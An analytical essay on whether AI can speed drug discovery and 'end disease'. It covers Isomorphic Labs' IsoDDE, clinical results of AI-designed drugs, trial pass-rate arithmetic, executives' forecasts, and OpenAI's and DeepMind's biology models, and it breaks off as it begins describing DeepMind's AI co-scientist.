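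A molecule that binds strongly to its target can still be useless as a drug. If the patient swallows it, it has to dissolve, pass through the wall of the gut, get through the liver without being broken down, and enter the right cells. It also has to avoid binding to other proteins, such as those that control the heartbeat. These requirements conflict. For example, making a molecule greasier often helps it bind and cross membranes but makes it harder to dissolve. Designers therefore look for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no available change improves one property without making another worse.

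Designers must also choose the right protein in the first place. If blocking it doesn't help patients, even a perfect molecule will fail.

### What IsoDDE does at each step

Isomorphic's system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), consists of several specialised models that predict how molecules behave, and AI agents that use those models to search for new drugs. In *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Jaderberg said the aim was "a very general drug design engine" that the company could apply again and again to different diseases. IsoDDE is general only within drug design, so its success wouldn't by itself show that medicine needs AGI.

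The main technical account is Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, published on February 10, 2026. IsoDDE needs only a protein's amino acid sequence to find its pockets. The company tested this on cereblon, the protein whose open shape AlphaFold 3 failed to predict. IsoDDE found both the well-known pocket, where thalidomide binds, and a cryptic one that scientists had discovered only recently. Clinical Laboratory International reports that it then placed a molecule in each with errors of 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. But the test was retrospective, because scientists already knew about both pockets. Finding an unknown pocket and confirming it in the laboratory would be stronger evidence. Isomorphic says it has also done this, but it has not published the details.

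In an essay for the company's fifth anniversary, Jaderberg described how the engine generates molecules. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026) gives a detailed but very enthusiastic account of the essay. A human designer specifies the target, the desired effect on it, and how selective, soluble and able to enter cells the drug must be. A design agent then spends two to four days searching for molecules. It first tries many unfamiliar chemical structures, then concentrates on the most promising and looks for good compromises between the required properties.

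In Jaderberg's example, which he calls "Target D", laboratory tests showed that the resulting molecules compared very well with reference molecules that had taken human experts three to five years. But the comparison is tilted in the AI's favour, because the two to four days cover only the computer search, while the three to five years cover a whole research effort. Isomorphic also chose which example to publish. And if the engine's training data included the reference molecules, or others like them, it benefited from those years of human work.

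Isomorphic Labs claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods, which simulate the movements of the atoms, at a fraction of the time and cost. If that holds up on new targets, this accuracy will be at least as useful as the better structure predictions, because entrants in the 2024 CASP competition ranked molecules by binding strength poorly even when they had the true structures.

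According to 新智元, the engine also predicts toxicity and absorption, but there is much less public evidence about these. None of the headline results in the February announcement concern them. Both are also harder to learn from public data, because drug companies keep many of their failures private.

IsoDDE also works on antibodies, large proteins that recognise a specific target and that drug companies use as medicines. On 334 unfamiliar antibody-target pairs, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, a free model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

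### The benchmark, and what outsiders can't check

Isomorphic's best-known result comes from a public test, Runs N' Poses, which Škrinjar and colleagues published in 2025. They wanted to know whether models like AlphaFold 3 had learned general rules about how small molecules bind to proteins, or had mostly memorised examples. They collected about 2,600 structures released after the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. They scored each one from 0 to 100 on how closely the binding pocket and the molecule's position in it resembled anything in the training data, then grouped the structures by score. A model that has only memorised examples will do well only on the groups that closely resemble its training data.

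In the hardest group, with similarity scores of 20 or less, IsoDDE placed the small molecule accurately about half the time, more than double AlphaFold 3's rate of about a quarter, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for familiar structures. In one of the hard cases, IsoDDE, unlike AlphaFold 3, correctly predicted how a molecule binds to NKG2D, a protein on immune cells. The molecule blocks NKG2D by binding in a cryptic pocket where two copies of the protein meet.

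This is the right kind of test for drug discovery because the most valuable targets are often unfamiliar. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, as calling the result "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He added that "we know nothing of the details".

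DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 and 3 at length in journals and let other scientists use them. Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private and has no plans to explain how it works. Outsiders can download the benchmark, but they can't run IsoDDE on it or on their own cases, or inspect the training data.

Škrinjar and colleagues measured similarity against public structures, but drug companies have many private ones. If IsoDDE had learned from private structures that resemble the test cases, those cases would be easier for it than their similarity scores suggest. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that the report followed Isomorphic's extensive efforts to form industry partnerships, so nobody outside knows how much private data might have contributed. Jaderberg told *Nature* that the versions of IsoDDE for partners use different data sources from the version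 in the report. Isomorphic's director of machine learning said its data strategy included public data, synthetic data and sources that it would try to license.

Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is making large improvements with public data. If he is right, open models should catch up soon, which would also show that Isomorphic's result is plausible. Even if the result is accurate, IsoDDE misplaces the molecule in about half of the hardest cases, and placing it correctly is only one step in designing a drug.

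### Investors and partners

Investors have put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic Labs over three rounds. Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, led the first two, of $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026. Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the third, of $5 billion, in November 2026. Alphabet invested again in the third round, and the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund took part in the last two. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the last two rounds were the two largest investments in any biotechnology company in 2026. The company is worth an estimated $50 billion, according to pharmaphorum, but Isomorphic declined to disclose a figure.

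At the time of the May round, Hassabis said "we have shown our approach is fundamentally sound". Investors may have seen confidential laboratory results that support this, but the public hasn't. The November announcement mentions "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology but gives no data.

The drug companies have committed much less money up front. Eli Lilly and Novartis signed the first partnerships in 2024 and paid $45 million and $37.5 million respectively. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* puts the further payments at up to $3 billion, but these depend on reaching research and development milestones, so less than 3% of the total was guaranteed. Such terms are common for early drug research and don't show that the partners doubt Isomorphic in particular, but they make the headline value of the deals poor evidence that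 the method works. Novartis's decision to expand its agreement a year later, after seeing some of the work, is more encouraging.

Johnson & Johnson became a partner in January 2026, and on November 19 Merck signed an agreement covering a single cancer target. Merck will supply data for IsoDDE, and Isomorphic will supply the drug designs, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Merck will handle the animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing. The first Isomorphic-designed drug to reach patients could therefore come from a partner. As of 2025, Isomorphic planned to run early trials of its own drugs and then license the drugs to larger companies.

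### What would show that the method works

The first trial will be a milestone because it will mean a regulator considers an Isomorphic molecule safe enough to test on people. It will be only weak evidence that AI designs better drugs, since conventional companies start hundreds of trials of new drugs every year. The time Isomorphic took to get from choosing the target to starting the trial, and the number of molecules its chemists had to make along the way, would be more informative. The company could publish both figures as soon as the trial begins.

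In Phase 1, doctors will test the predictions about absorption and toxicity by measuring how much of the drug reaches the blood and what side effects it causes. Phase 2 will also test the choice of target. IsoDDE's published strengths, finding pockets and predicting binding, help much less with that choice. This is partly why Hassabis wants to build a "virtual cell", a simulation that could predict an intervention's effects before anyone tries it on a patient. *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, even before any trial, Jaderberg has found laboratory work "humbling when rubber meets the road". In the same article, Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, suggests that AI could eventually take five years off drug discovery but can't replace safety trials in people.

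The strongest evidence would be a success rate well above the industry's roughly one in ten. One approval wouldn't be enough, because a company with ordinary drugs and ten candidates in trials would have a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Five approvals from 20 candidates would be hard to attribute to luck, because a company with the industry's success rate would have only about a 4% chance of getting at least that many. The comparison would also have to allow for the choice of targets, since drugs for well-understood proteins succeed more often. Because trials take so long, such a result is unlikely before the late 2030s, even if Isomorphic starts its first trials soon.

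## The claim that AI could end disease within about a decade

Isomorphic's stated mission, to "one day solve all disease", has no date. The estimate of about a decade comes from Hassabis's April 2025 interview with the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports that he believed the end of disease "could be within reach in the next decade". His own words were more cautious. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), a futurist's blog, he said that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases" with AI's help. When the interviewer asked whether AI could eventually end disease, he replied that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

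That puts the date at about 2035, and Hassabis hasn't withdrawn it. In June 2026 an interviewer told him that he had been very vocal about possibly curing all disease in ten years, and he didn't dispute this (Nickson, 2026, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*). In October he was vaguer, saying that he expected people to feel the benefits of AI first in their health and saw no insurmountable obstacle (澎湃新闻, 2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*). In a talk at Stanford, he also called some of his peers "way too certain" and said it was time to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer" (McDowell, 2026).

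### OpenAI's shorter deadlines

In early November 2026, Brockman told a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference to expect "real significant strides and impacts on biology, health, and curing of diseases" within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that he also spoke of "death becoming a choice", without giving a date. The 18 months end in May 2028. A drug that starts human trials now is very unlikely to win approval by then, so the strides would have to come from drugs already in late trials, laboratory findings, or better diagnosis and care. The forecast will be hard to judge because Brockman didn't say how much progress would count as a significant stride.

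Altman's forecast is more modest. In October 2026 he said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). He acknowledged that testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still take time. Taken literally, his hope has already been fulfilled, since several other companies have AI-designed candidates for serious diseases in trials. But Altman linked it to AI's recent progress in mathematics, so he probably meant a discovery by a general-purpose model.

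Two months earlier, in an August interview with David Senra, Altman had criticised people in AI who offer the world a cure for all disease and cheap goods if everyone else gives up power over the future. He called this "a terrible sales pitch". Some reports took him to be backing away from medical promises, and The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) called the interview an apparent U-turn. But he objected to the bargain and didn't say that the cures wouldn't come. In May he had said that AI would help treat most diseases by 2035, and in June he had described a new data centre in Michigan as a place where "cancer gets cured".

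Sam Altman comes closer to a retreat in a November report from a Yemeni news agency. وكالة خبر للأنباء's *سام ألتمان يرفض وعود شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعلاج السرطان* (2026) reports that he criticised technology companies for marketing AI with exaggerated promises, such as eliminating cancer. That criticism applies to his own remark in Michigan.

The New World suggests that Altman's target in August was Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Amodei had just written that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win their trust. Three months later, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. This claim is bolder than anything Hassabis said on *60 Minutes*. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former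 health minister, replied that it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A few had reached the last stages of testing.

The best test of AI's contribution so far is rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

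Xu and colleagues published the results of a small Phase 2 (Phase 2a) trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups for 12 weeks. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at doses of 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. The trial was mainly meant to check safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each drug group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

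The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The rise is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But the groups were tiny, and the 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with a range from just below zero to about 245, so chance could explain it.

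Insilico is now testing rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, and the first patient took the drug in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due around October 2029.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% of those on placebo. Differences that large leave little doubt that the drug works. Takeda, which bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

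If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-designed drug, but Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus's chemists identified the drug in 2020, using physics-based simulation together with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. It blocks a protein called TYK2, which was not a new target. The FDA approved another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, for the same disease in 2022. Approval of zasocitinib would therefore be good evidence that computers help chemists make better molecules, but little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

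The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI. It also has a known target, and its advantage is that patients would need an injection only every six months. Two Phase 3 trials, each planned to enroll 786 people, should report in late 2028 or early 2029.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug "AI-designed". Companies use AI to choose a target, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and some use it for only one of these. On the loosest definition, AI has already produced an approved treatment. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used software that links facts from medical papers to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug already on the market, for Covid-19. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and in 2022 the FDA fully approved it for Covid-19 patients in hospital. This was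 a real and fast success, but doctors already knew the drug's side effects.

Other AI candidates have failed:

- **DSP-1181**, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials. Sumitomo and Exscientia dropped it after Phase 1.
- **BEN-2293**, BenevolentAI's cream for eczema, was safe in a Phase 2a trial in 2023 but didn't reduce itching or inflammation.
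- **REC-994** was an existing compound that Recursion picked out with AI for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early signs of benefit faded with longer treatment, and Recursion stopped work on it in 2025.
- **VRG50635** was Verge Genomics' drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. Verge used AI to find its target. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that it never got past an early trial.

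Most of these drugs were tolerable but didn't help patients enough, which is also the usual reason conventional drugs fail. Bilodeau notes that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. In the best-known count, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Four out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 74%, and even the Phase 1 result is compatible with a rate of 68%, which would be no better than average.

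### The arithmetic

According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25–30% pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives 5.8% to 6.9%, so about one drug in 16 passes all three phases. An industry survey covering 2011 to 2020 found a lower pass rate for Phase 1 (52%) and a higher one for Phase 3 (58%), but a similar overall approval rate of about 8%.

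The table shows what would happen if AI improved the pass rates, taking 27.5% as today's figure for Phase 3.

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Pass all three | Candidates per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6% | 16 |
| Much safer molecules | 90% | 33% | 27.5% | 8% | 12 |
| Phase 2 rate doubles | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 13% | 8 |
| Phase 2 and 3 rates double | 70% | 66% | 55% | 25% | 4 |
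| 80% in every phase | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | 2 |

Better molecules alone make only a modest difference, because most candidates get through Phase 1 anyway. The large gains are in Phases 2 and 3, where a drug has to help patients and the choice of target matters as much as the quality of the molecule. For half of all candidates to succeed, the pass rate in each phase would have to average about 79%. No group of AI drugs has come close to 79% in Phase 2.

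Pass rates determine how many drugs succeed, but not how soon. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, with five for discovery and laboratory work and seven for trials and review. If AI cuts the five years to one, the whole process still takes eight years, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Even if discovery and laboratory work took no time, trials and review would still take seven years, and ten is more usual.

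Hassabis tends to blur this distinction. On *60 Minutes* he said that it takes "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug" and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But the ten years and the billions include the trials, and the months or weeks would cover only the design. In June 2026 he said that what "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost" is the search for the right molecule, with trials as a final check. Nickson pointed out the difficulty, that a cure would still be ten years away if the search took weeks and validation took ten years. Pharmaceutical executives make the same objection in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

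With rentosertib, for example, Insilico says it went from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months, which is very fast. The first volunteers took the drug around the start of 2022. If all goes well, a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts, which would be late 2029 or 2030, about eight years after human testing began.

Ten years from Hassabis's interview is April 2035. If trials and review take seven years, a drug has to enter trials by April 2028 to finish by then. If they take ten, it had to be in trials already when he spoke. Isomorphic still had no drug in trials in mid-November 2026.

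The number of diseases is also a problem. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, many of them for diseases that already have treatments. If AI quadrupled the overall success rate, as in the table's fourth row, and companies tested as many candidates as they do now, the FDA would approve about 200 a year. There are roughly 7,000 rare diseases, and most have no approved treatment. Even if every new drug treated a different one, covering them all would take 35 years, and the higher rate wouldn't begin until the better candidates had finished their trials.

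### What could change the numbers

The pass rates and the length of trials can both change, and there is evidence that some of the proposed improvements work.

**Better targets.** Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval when human genetic evidence linked the target to the disease. If people born with a weak version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent it. Multiplying today's 6% success rate by 2.6 gives about 16%. AI could extend this method by working out which genetic differences matter, as DeepMind is trying to do with AlphaGenome. But many diseases have no clear genetic lead, and Verge's failure in ALS shows that a target from AI analysis of patient data can still be wrong.

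**Simulated cells.** Hassabis's more ambitious answer is the virtual cell he hopes to build. Most current attempts model gene activity. Researchers switch one or two genes on or off in each of thousands of cells and measure how active all the other genes become. They train a model on the results, then use it to predict the effect of a change that wasn't in the experiments. A good enough model would let scientists try millions of interventions on a computer and test only the best in the laboratory.

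In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven deep learning models of this kind with some deliberately crude methods. One crude method, for example, predicted the effect of changing two genes at once by adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven models consistently did better than the crude methods. The same year, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a newer model called State, trained on data from more than 100 million altered cells. The institute reported better results than simple baselines, so more data may help, as it did for proteins.

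Even a perfect simulation of a cell would be far from a simulation of a patient. Alzheimer's develops over decades in a brain with many kinds of cell, along with blood vessels and an immune system. A drug for it also has to survive the gut and the liver. Regulators would want a simulation's predictions to have matched the results of many real trials before they let it replace any part of one, and building that record would take years.

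AI could help drug developers choose which patients to include in trials. A drug may work in only some of the people who have a disease. Trastuzumab, for example, helps the roughly one in six breast cancer patients whose tumours make too much of a protein called HER2, and a trial in all breast cancer patients might well have missed the benefit. In the 2011–2020 industry survey, drugs whose developers selected patients with a biological test reached approval 16% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest. Some of that gap probably exists because companies have such tests mainly for diseases they already understand. AI could use scans and genetic data to find more groups of patients whom a drug is likely to help. Trials in these groups can be smaller, but each approval then covers fewer people.

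Covid-19 showed how quick trials can be. The British RECOVERY trial tested several treatments at once in ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork. It took about 100 days to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Vaccine makers ran trial phases in parallel, built factories before they had results, and had authorised vaccines within a year. Governments paid for much of this, and there were plenty of patients. Treatments could also be tested quickly because doctors knew within 28 days whether a Covid patient had survived. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs commonly follow each patient for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly, and better computers won't change that.

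AI is already speeding up some of the office work in clinical trials. Anthropic says its models can cut the time to write trial reports "from months to minutes", according to Constantin. This helps, but most of a trial's length comes from recruiting and following patients.

**Regulatory reform.** Altman has said that the path from discovery to patients could be improved without giving up the protection that safety tests provide. But if reform only speeds up the review of applications, it will save less than a year. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months once it has accepted an application, and a priority review takes about six. In 2025 the agency introduced a scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months.

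Regulators can save much more time by accepting earlier evidence, such as tumour shrinkage rather than longer survival. The FDA already does this for some serious diseases under accelerated approval, and requires companies to confirm the benefit later. Liu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 such cancer drug approvals for more than five years and found that later trials had confirmed a benefit to patients in only 43% of them. AI could make this approach safer if it found early signs that predict long-term benefit more reliably, but researchers can confirm this only by comparing those signs with long-term results.

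If everything went well, discovery might take one year, trials four and review six months, so a drug that researchers began in early 2027 could be on sale by mid-2032. It is therefore reasonable to hope for several important new medicines before 2035, though that is a much smaller claim than an end to disease. The hope is most reasonable for diseases where doctors can quickly see whether a treatment works.

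### Cures, prevention and access

Many successful drugs control a disease without curing it. Zasocitinib clears the skin of most psoriasis patients, but the disease usually returns when people stop treatment. Modern HIV drugs give patients a nearly normal lifespan without removing the virus. The goal of "solving" disease is easier to reach if it includes this kind of control, though patients would then need the drugs for life.

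Ending a disease usually means preventing it. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and they did it with a vaccine, without ever having a cure. But prevention takes even longer to prove than treatment, because researchers have to follow healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. Regulators first approved a vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, in 2006, on evidence that it prevented infections and precancerous changes. Large studies showing that it prevented the cancer itself began to appear only in 2020. A new pill given to middle-aged people to prevent dementia would face a similar wait, however quickly AI designed it.

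A cure also doesn't end a disease if people can't get it. Since 2014, doctors have been able to cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients with a few months of tablets. The first of these drugs cost $84,000 a course in the United States, although generic versions are now cheap in many countries. By 2022, according to the World Health Organization, only about a fifth of infected people had received treatment, and around 50 million still had the disease. Tuberculosis has been curable for more than 70 years and still kills over a million people a year. Many of these patients don't know they are infected, or live far from a clinic that could treat them.

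Hassabis proposes to improve access by making drugs much cheaper to develop. He told the Stanford audience that Isomorphic might bring the cost down from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or less. The company could then earn its money from drugs for diseases of rich countries and find cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. He also said AlphaFold had given researchers studying neglected diseases protein structures they would otherwise have had to work out slowly in the laboratory.

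Cheaper discovery alone can't cut the cost that far. Bilodeau cites $2.6 billion per drug, which matches an influential 2016 estimate by DiMasi and colleagues. Their figure includes the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Only about $1.1 billion of it was for work before human trials, so even if that work were free, about $1.5 billion would remain. To reach tens of millions, Isomorphic would also need far fewer failures and much cheaper trials.

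## General-purpose AI in biology and medical care

The AI-designed drugs that have reached trials came from specialised software and the chemists who used it. Altman and Brockman base their hopes for medicine on general-purpose models such as GPT-6, which have only recently begun to produce results in laboratories and clinics. In most cases, the model's developer or a partner it chose did the testing.

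### Proteins designed with GPT-6

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that the models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The main experiment was on minibinders, very small proteins built to attach to a chosen spot on a larger protein. A minibinder on the right spot can block a disease-causing protein, much as an antibody drug does.

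To make a minibinder, a designer decides where it should attach and draws a three-dimensional shape that fits there. The designer then needs a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. A structure-prediction program checks which candidate sequences are likely to fold and bind as intended, and a laboratory makes the best ones.

GPT-6.2 did the first part of this work. It proposed how a designed protein might interact with IL-7Rα, a protein on immune cells, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow this, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialised models did most of the rest. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SolubleMPNN generated the amino acid sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected which designs to make.

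OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made 322 designs for five human proteins and found evidence that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. The number of hits per target ranged from one for TrkA to 18 for IL-17A, which is involved in inflammation.

For comparison, 凤凰网 cites the 19% success rate that RFdiffusion, a specialised program from Baker's group, achieved on five targets in 2023. OpenAI replies that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding. That is true, but specialised models did the filtering, so GPT-6.2's own contribution is hard to measure. A fairer test would put shapes from both programs through the same filters and laboratory measurement.

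In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself, starting from the structures of proteins that already bound to a target. Of its designs, 85% worked for a protein called MDM2 and 62% for VEGF-A, which helps tumours grow blood vessels. When it redesigned parts of antibodies, about two-thirds of the new versions still bound. Redesigning a working protein is easier than inventing one, but the new VEGF-A sequences typically differed from the original in half of their amino acids.

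The computer tests gave mixed results. GPT-6.2 placed small molecules in proteins correctly 93% of the time on a benchmark called PoseBusters, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. But DiffDock-L is a weak competitor, since AlphaFold 3 scored about 75% on the same benchmark without being given the proteins' solved structures. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the answers, because the test structures were public. On predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A score below 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is wrong, so OpenAI's general-purpose models still can't predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold 2 did in 2020.

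DeepMind had already designed binders for the same five proteins with a specialised model, described in *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024). The model succeeded on those five and on two viral proteins, but failed on an eighth target, TNFα, which DeepMind had chosen for its difficulty. Three research groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London then examined some of the stronger binders, confirming that they attached as predicted and that some stopped the Covid-19 virus from infecting cells. OpenAI's designs have had no comparable test, and Faisal notes that the company has published no figures for binding strength, potency or toxicity.

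GPT-6 therefore hasn't given medicine a new ability. The result is interesting because a general-purpose model came partway to matching a specialised one, and because biologists can direct it in ordinary language, for example by asking for a certain number of coils.

### Reprogramming cells with Retro Biosciences

OpenAI's most striking biological result came from a model that was only partly general-purpose. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI made by training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structural data. Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, used it to redesign two of the four Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions convert fewer than 0.1% of cells and can take three weeks or more.

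Retro's scientists asked the model for new versions of a factor called SOX2 and tested them in human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30% outperformed the natural protein, although on average they differed from it in over 100 of its 317 amino acids. Conventional screens, which change only a few amino acids at a time, usually succeed less than 10% of the time. For the other factor, KLF4, nearly half the model's suggestions beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. An earlier attempt by human experts produced one success in 19.

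OpenAI's headline figure is a more than 50-fold increase in stem cell markers, molecules that show a cell is changing back into a stem cell. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the natural factors had produced almost none of the later markers by day 10, so even a small increase would be a large multiple. In a more informative follow-up experiment, the team used cells from three donors over 50 and a different delivery method, and more than 30% of the cells began to show key markers within seven days. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic types of tissue.

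The redesigned factors also seemed to reduce DNA damage, which OpenAI takes as a sign that they could help to rejuvenate cells. The evidence for this is weaker, because the reported p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04, and with several comparisons in one experiment, one or two such results could be due to chance.

OpenAI says the main finding has held up across donors, cell types and delivery methods, but it names no outside laboratory that has repeated it. Altman has personally invested $180 million in Retro, according to The Decoder. OpenAI discloses that he is an investor and says its research team set up the collaboration. All the experiments were on cells in dishes, and any treatment would have to avoid causing tumours, a known danger with reprogrammed cells.

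OpenAI presents the work as an example of what "a domain-specific model" can do on a focused problem. By that description, the model is closer to AlphaFold than to AGI, though it started from a general-purpose model.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's product for biologists is GPT-Rosalind, a version of its general-purpose models adapted for the life sciences. It reads papers, searches databases, analyses data and plans experiments. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for approved organisations in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), opened it to approved organisations worldwide around the beginning of June, and ended its research preview in September. Access is restricted because the model's knowledge could also help someone make a biological weapon. Early customers included Amgen and Moderna.

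The most useful published test of GPT-Rosalind used RNA sequences that had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, compared the model's work with 57 past scores by human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do and around the 84th at designing new sequences.

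However, counting only the best of ten attempts favors the model. The best of ten human scores picked at random would typically be at about the 93rd percentile (0.5 to the power of 1/10 is about 0.93). The model's attempts probably varied less than the work of ten different people, so luck may have helped it less than this comparison suggests. Even so, the result is more consistent with the ability of a good human expert than with superhuman ability.

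OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind around the beginning of June. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the new version with GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model at the time, on tests the company designed.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Help with real laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% |

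The small margins suggest that most of GPT-Rosalind's ability comes from the general-purpose model underneath, which supports OpenAI's bet on general-purpose AI. But both models failed most of the chemistry and genomics questions. These are also only test results, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that GPT-Rosalind helped a customer find a better drug candidate or find one sooner.

A little evidence comes from real experiments with a general-purpose model. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up in which it has invested, to see whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method of cloning DNA, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy them. GPT-5 suggested changes, and the laboratory tested them and gave the model the results for the next round. The final method was 79 times as efficient as the starting one and included a mechanism that OpenAI describes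 as novel. Cloning suits this approach because the laboratory gets a clear numerical result within days. Testing whether a drug slows dementia takes years, so a model would get very few rounds.

### DeepMind's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. It is meant to help researchers at an earlier stage, when they are deciding which idea to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. The system consists of several agents that all run on the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 but have different instructions.

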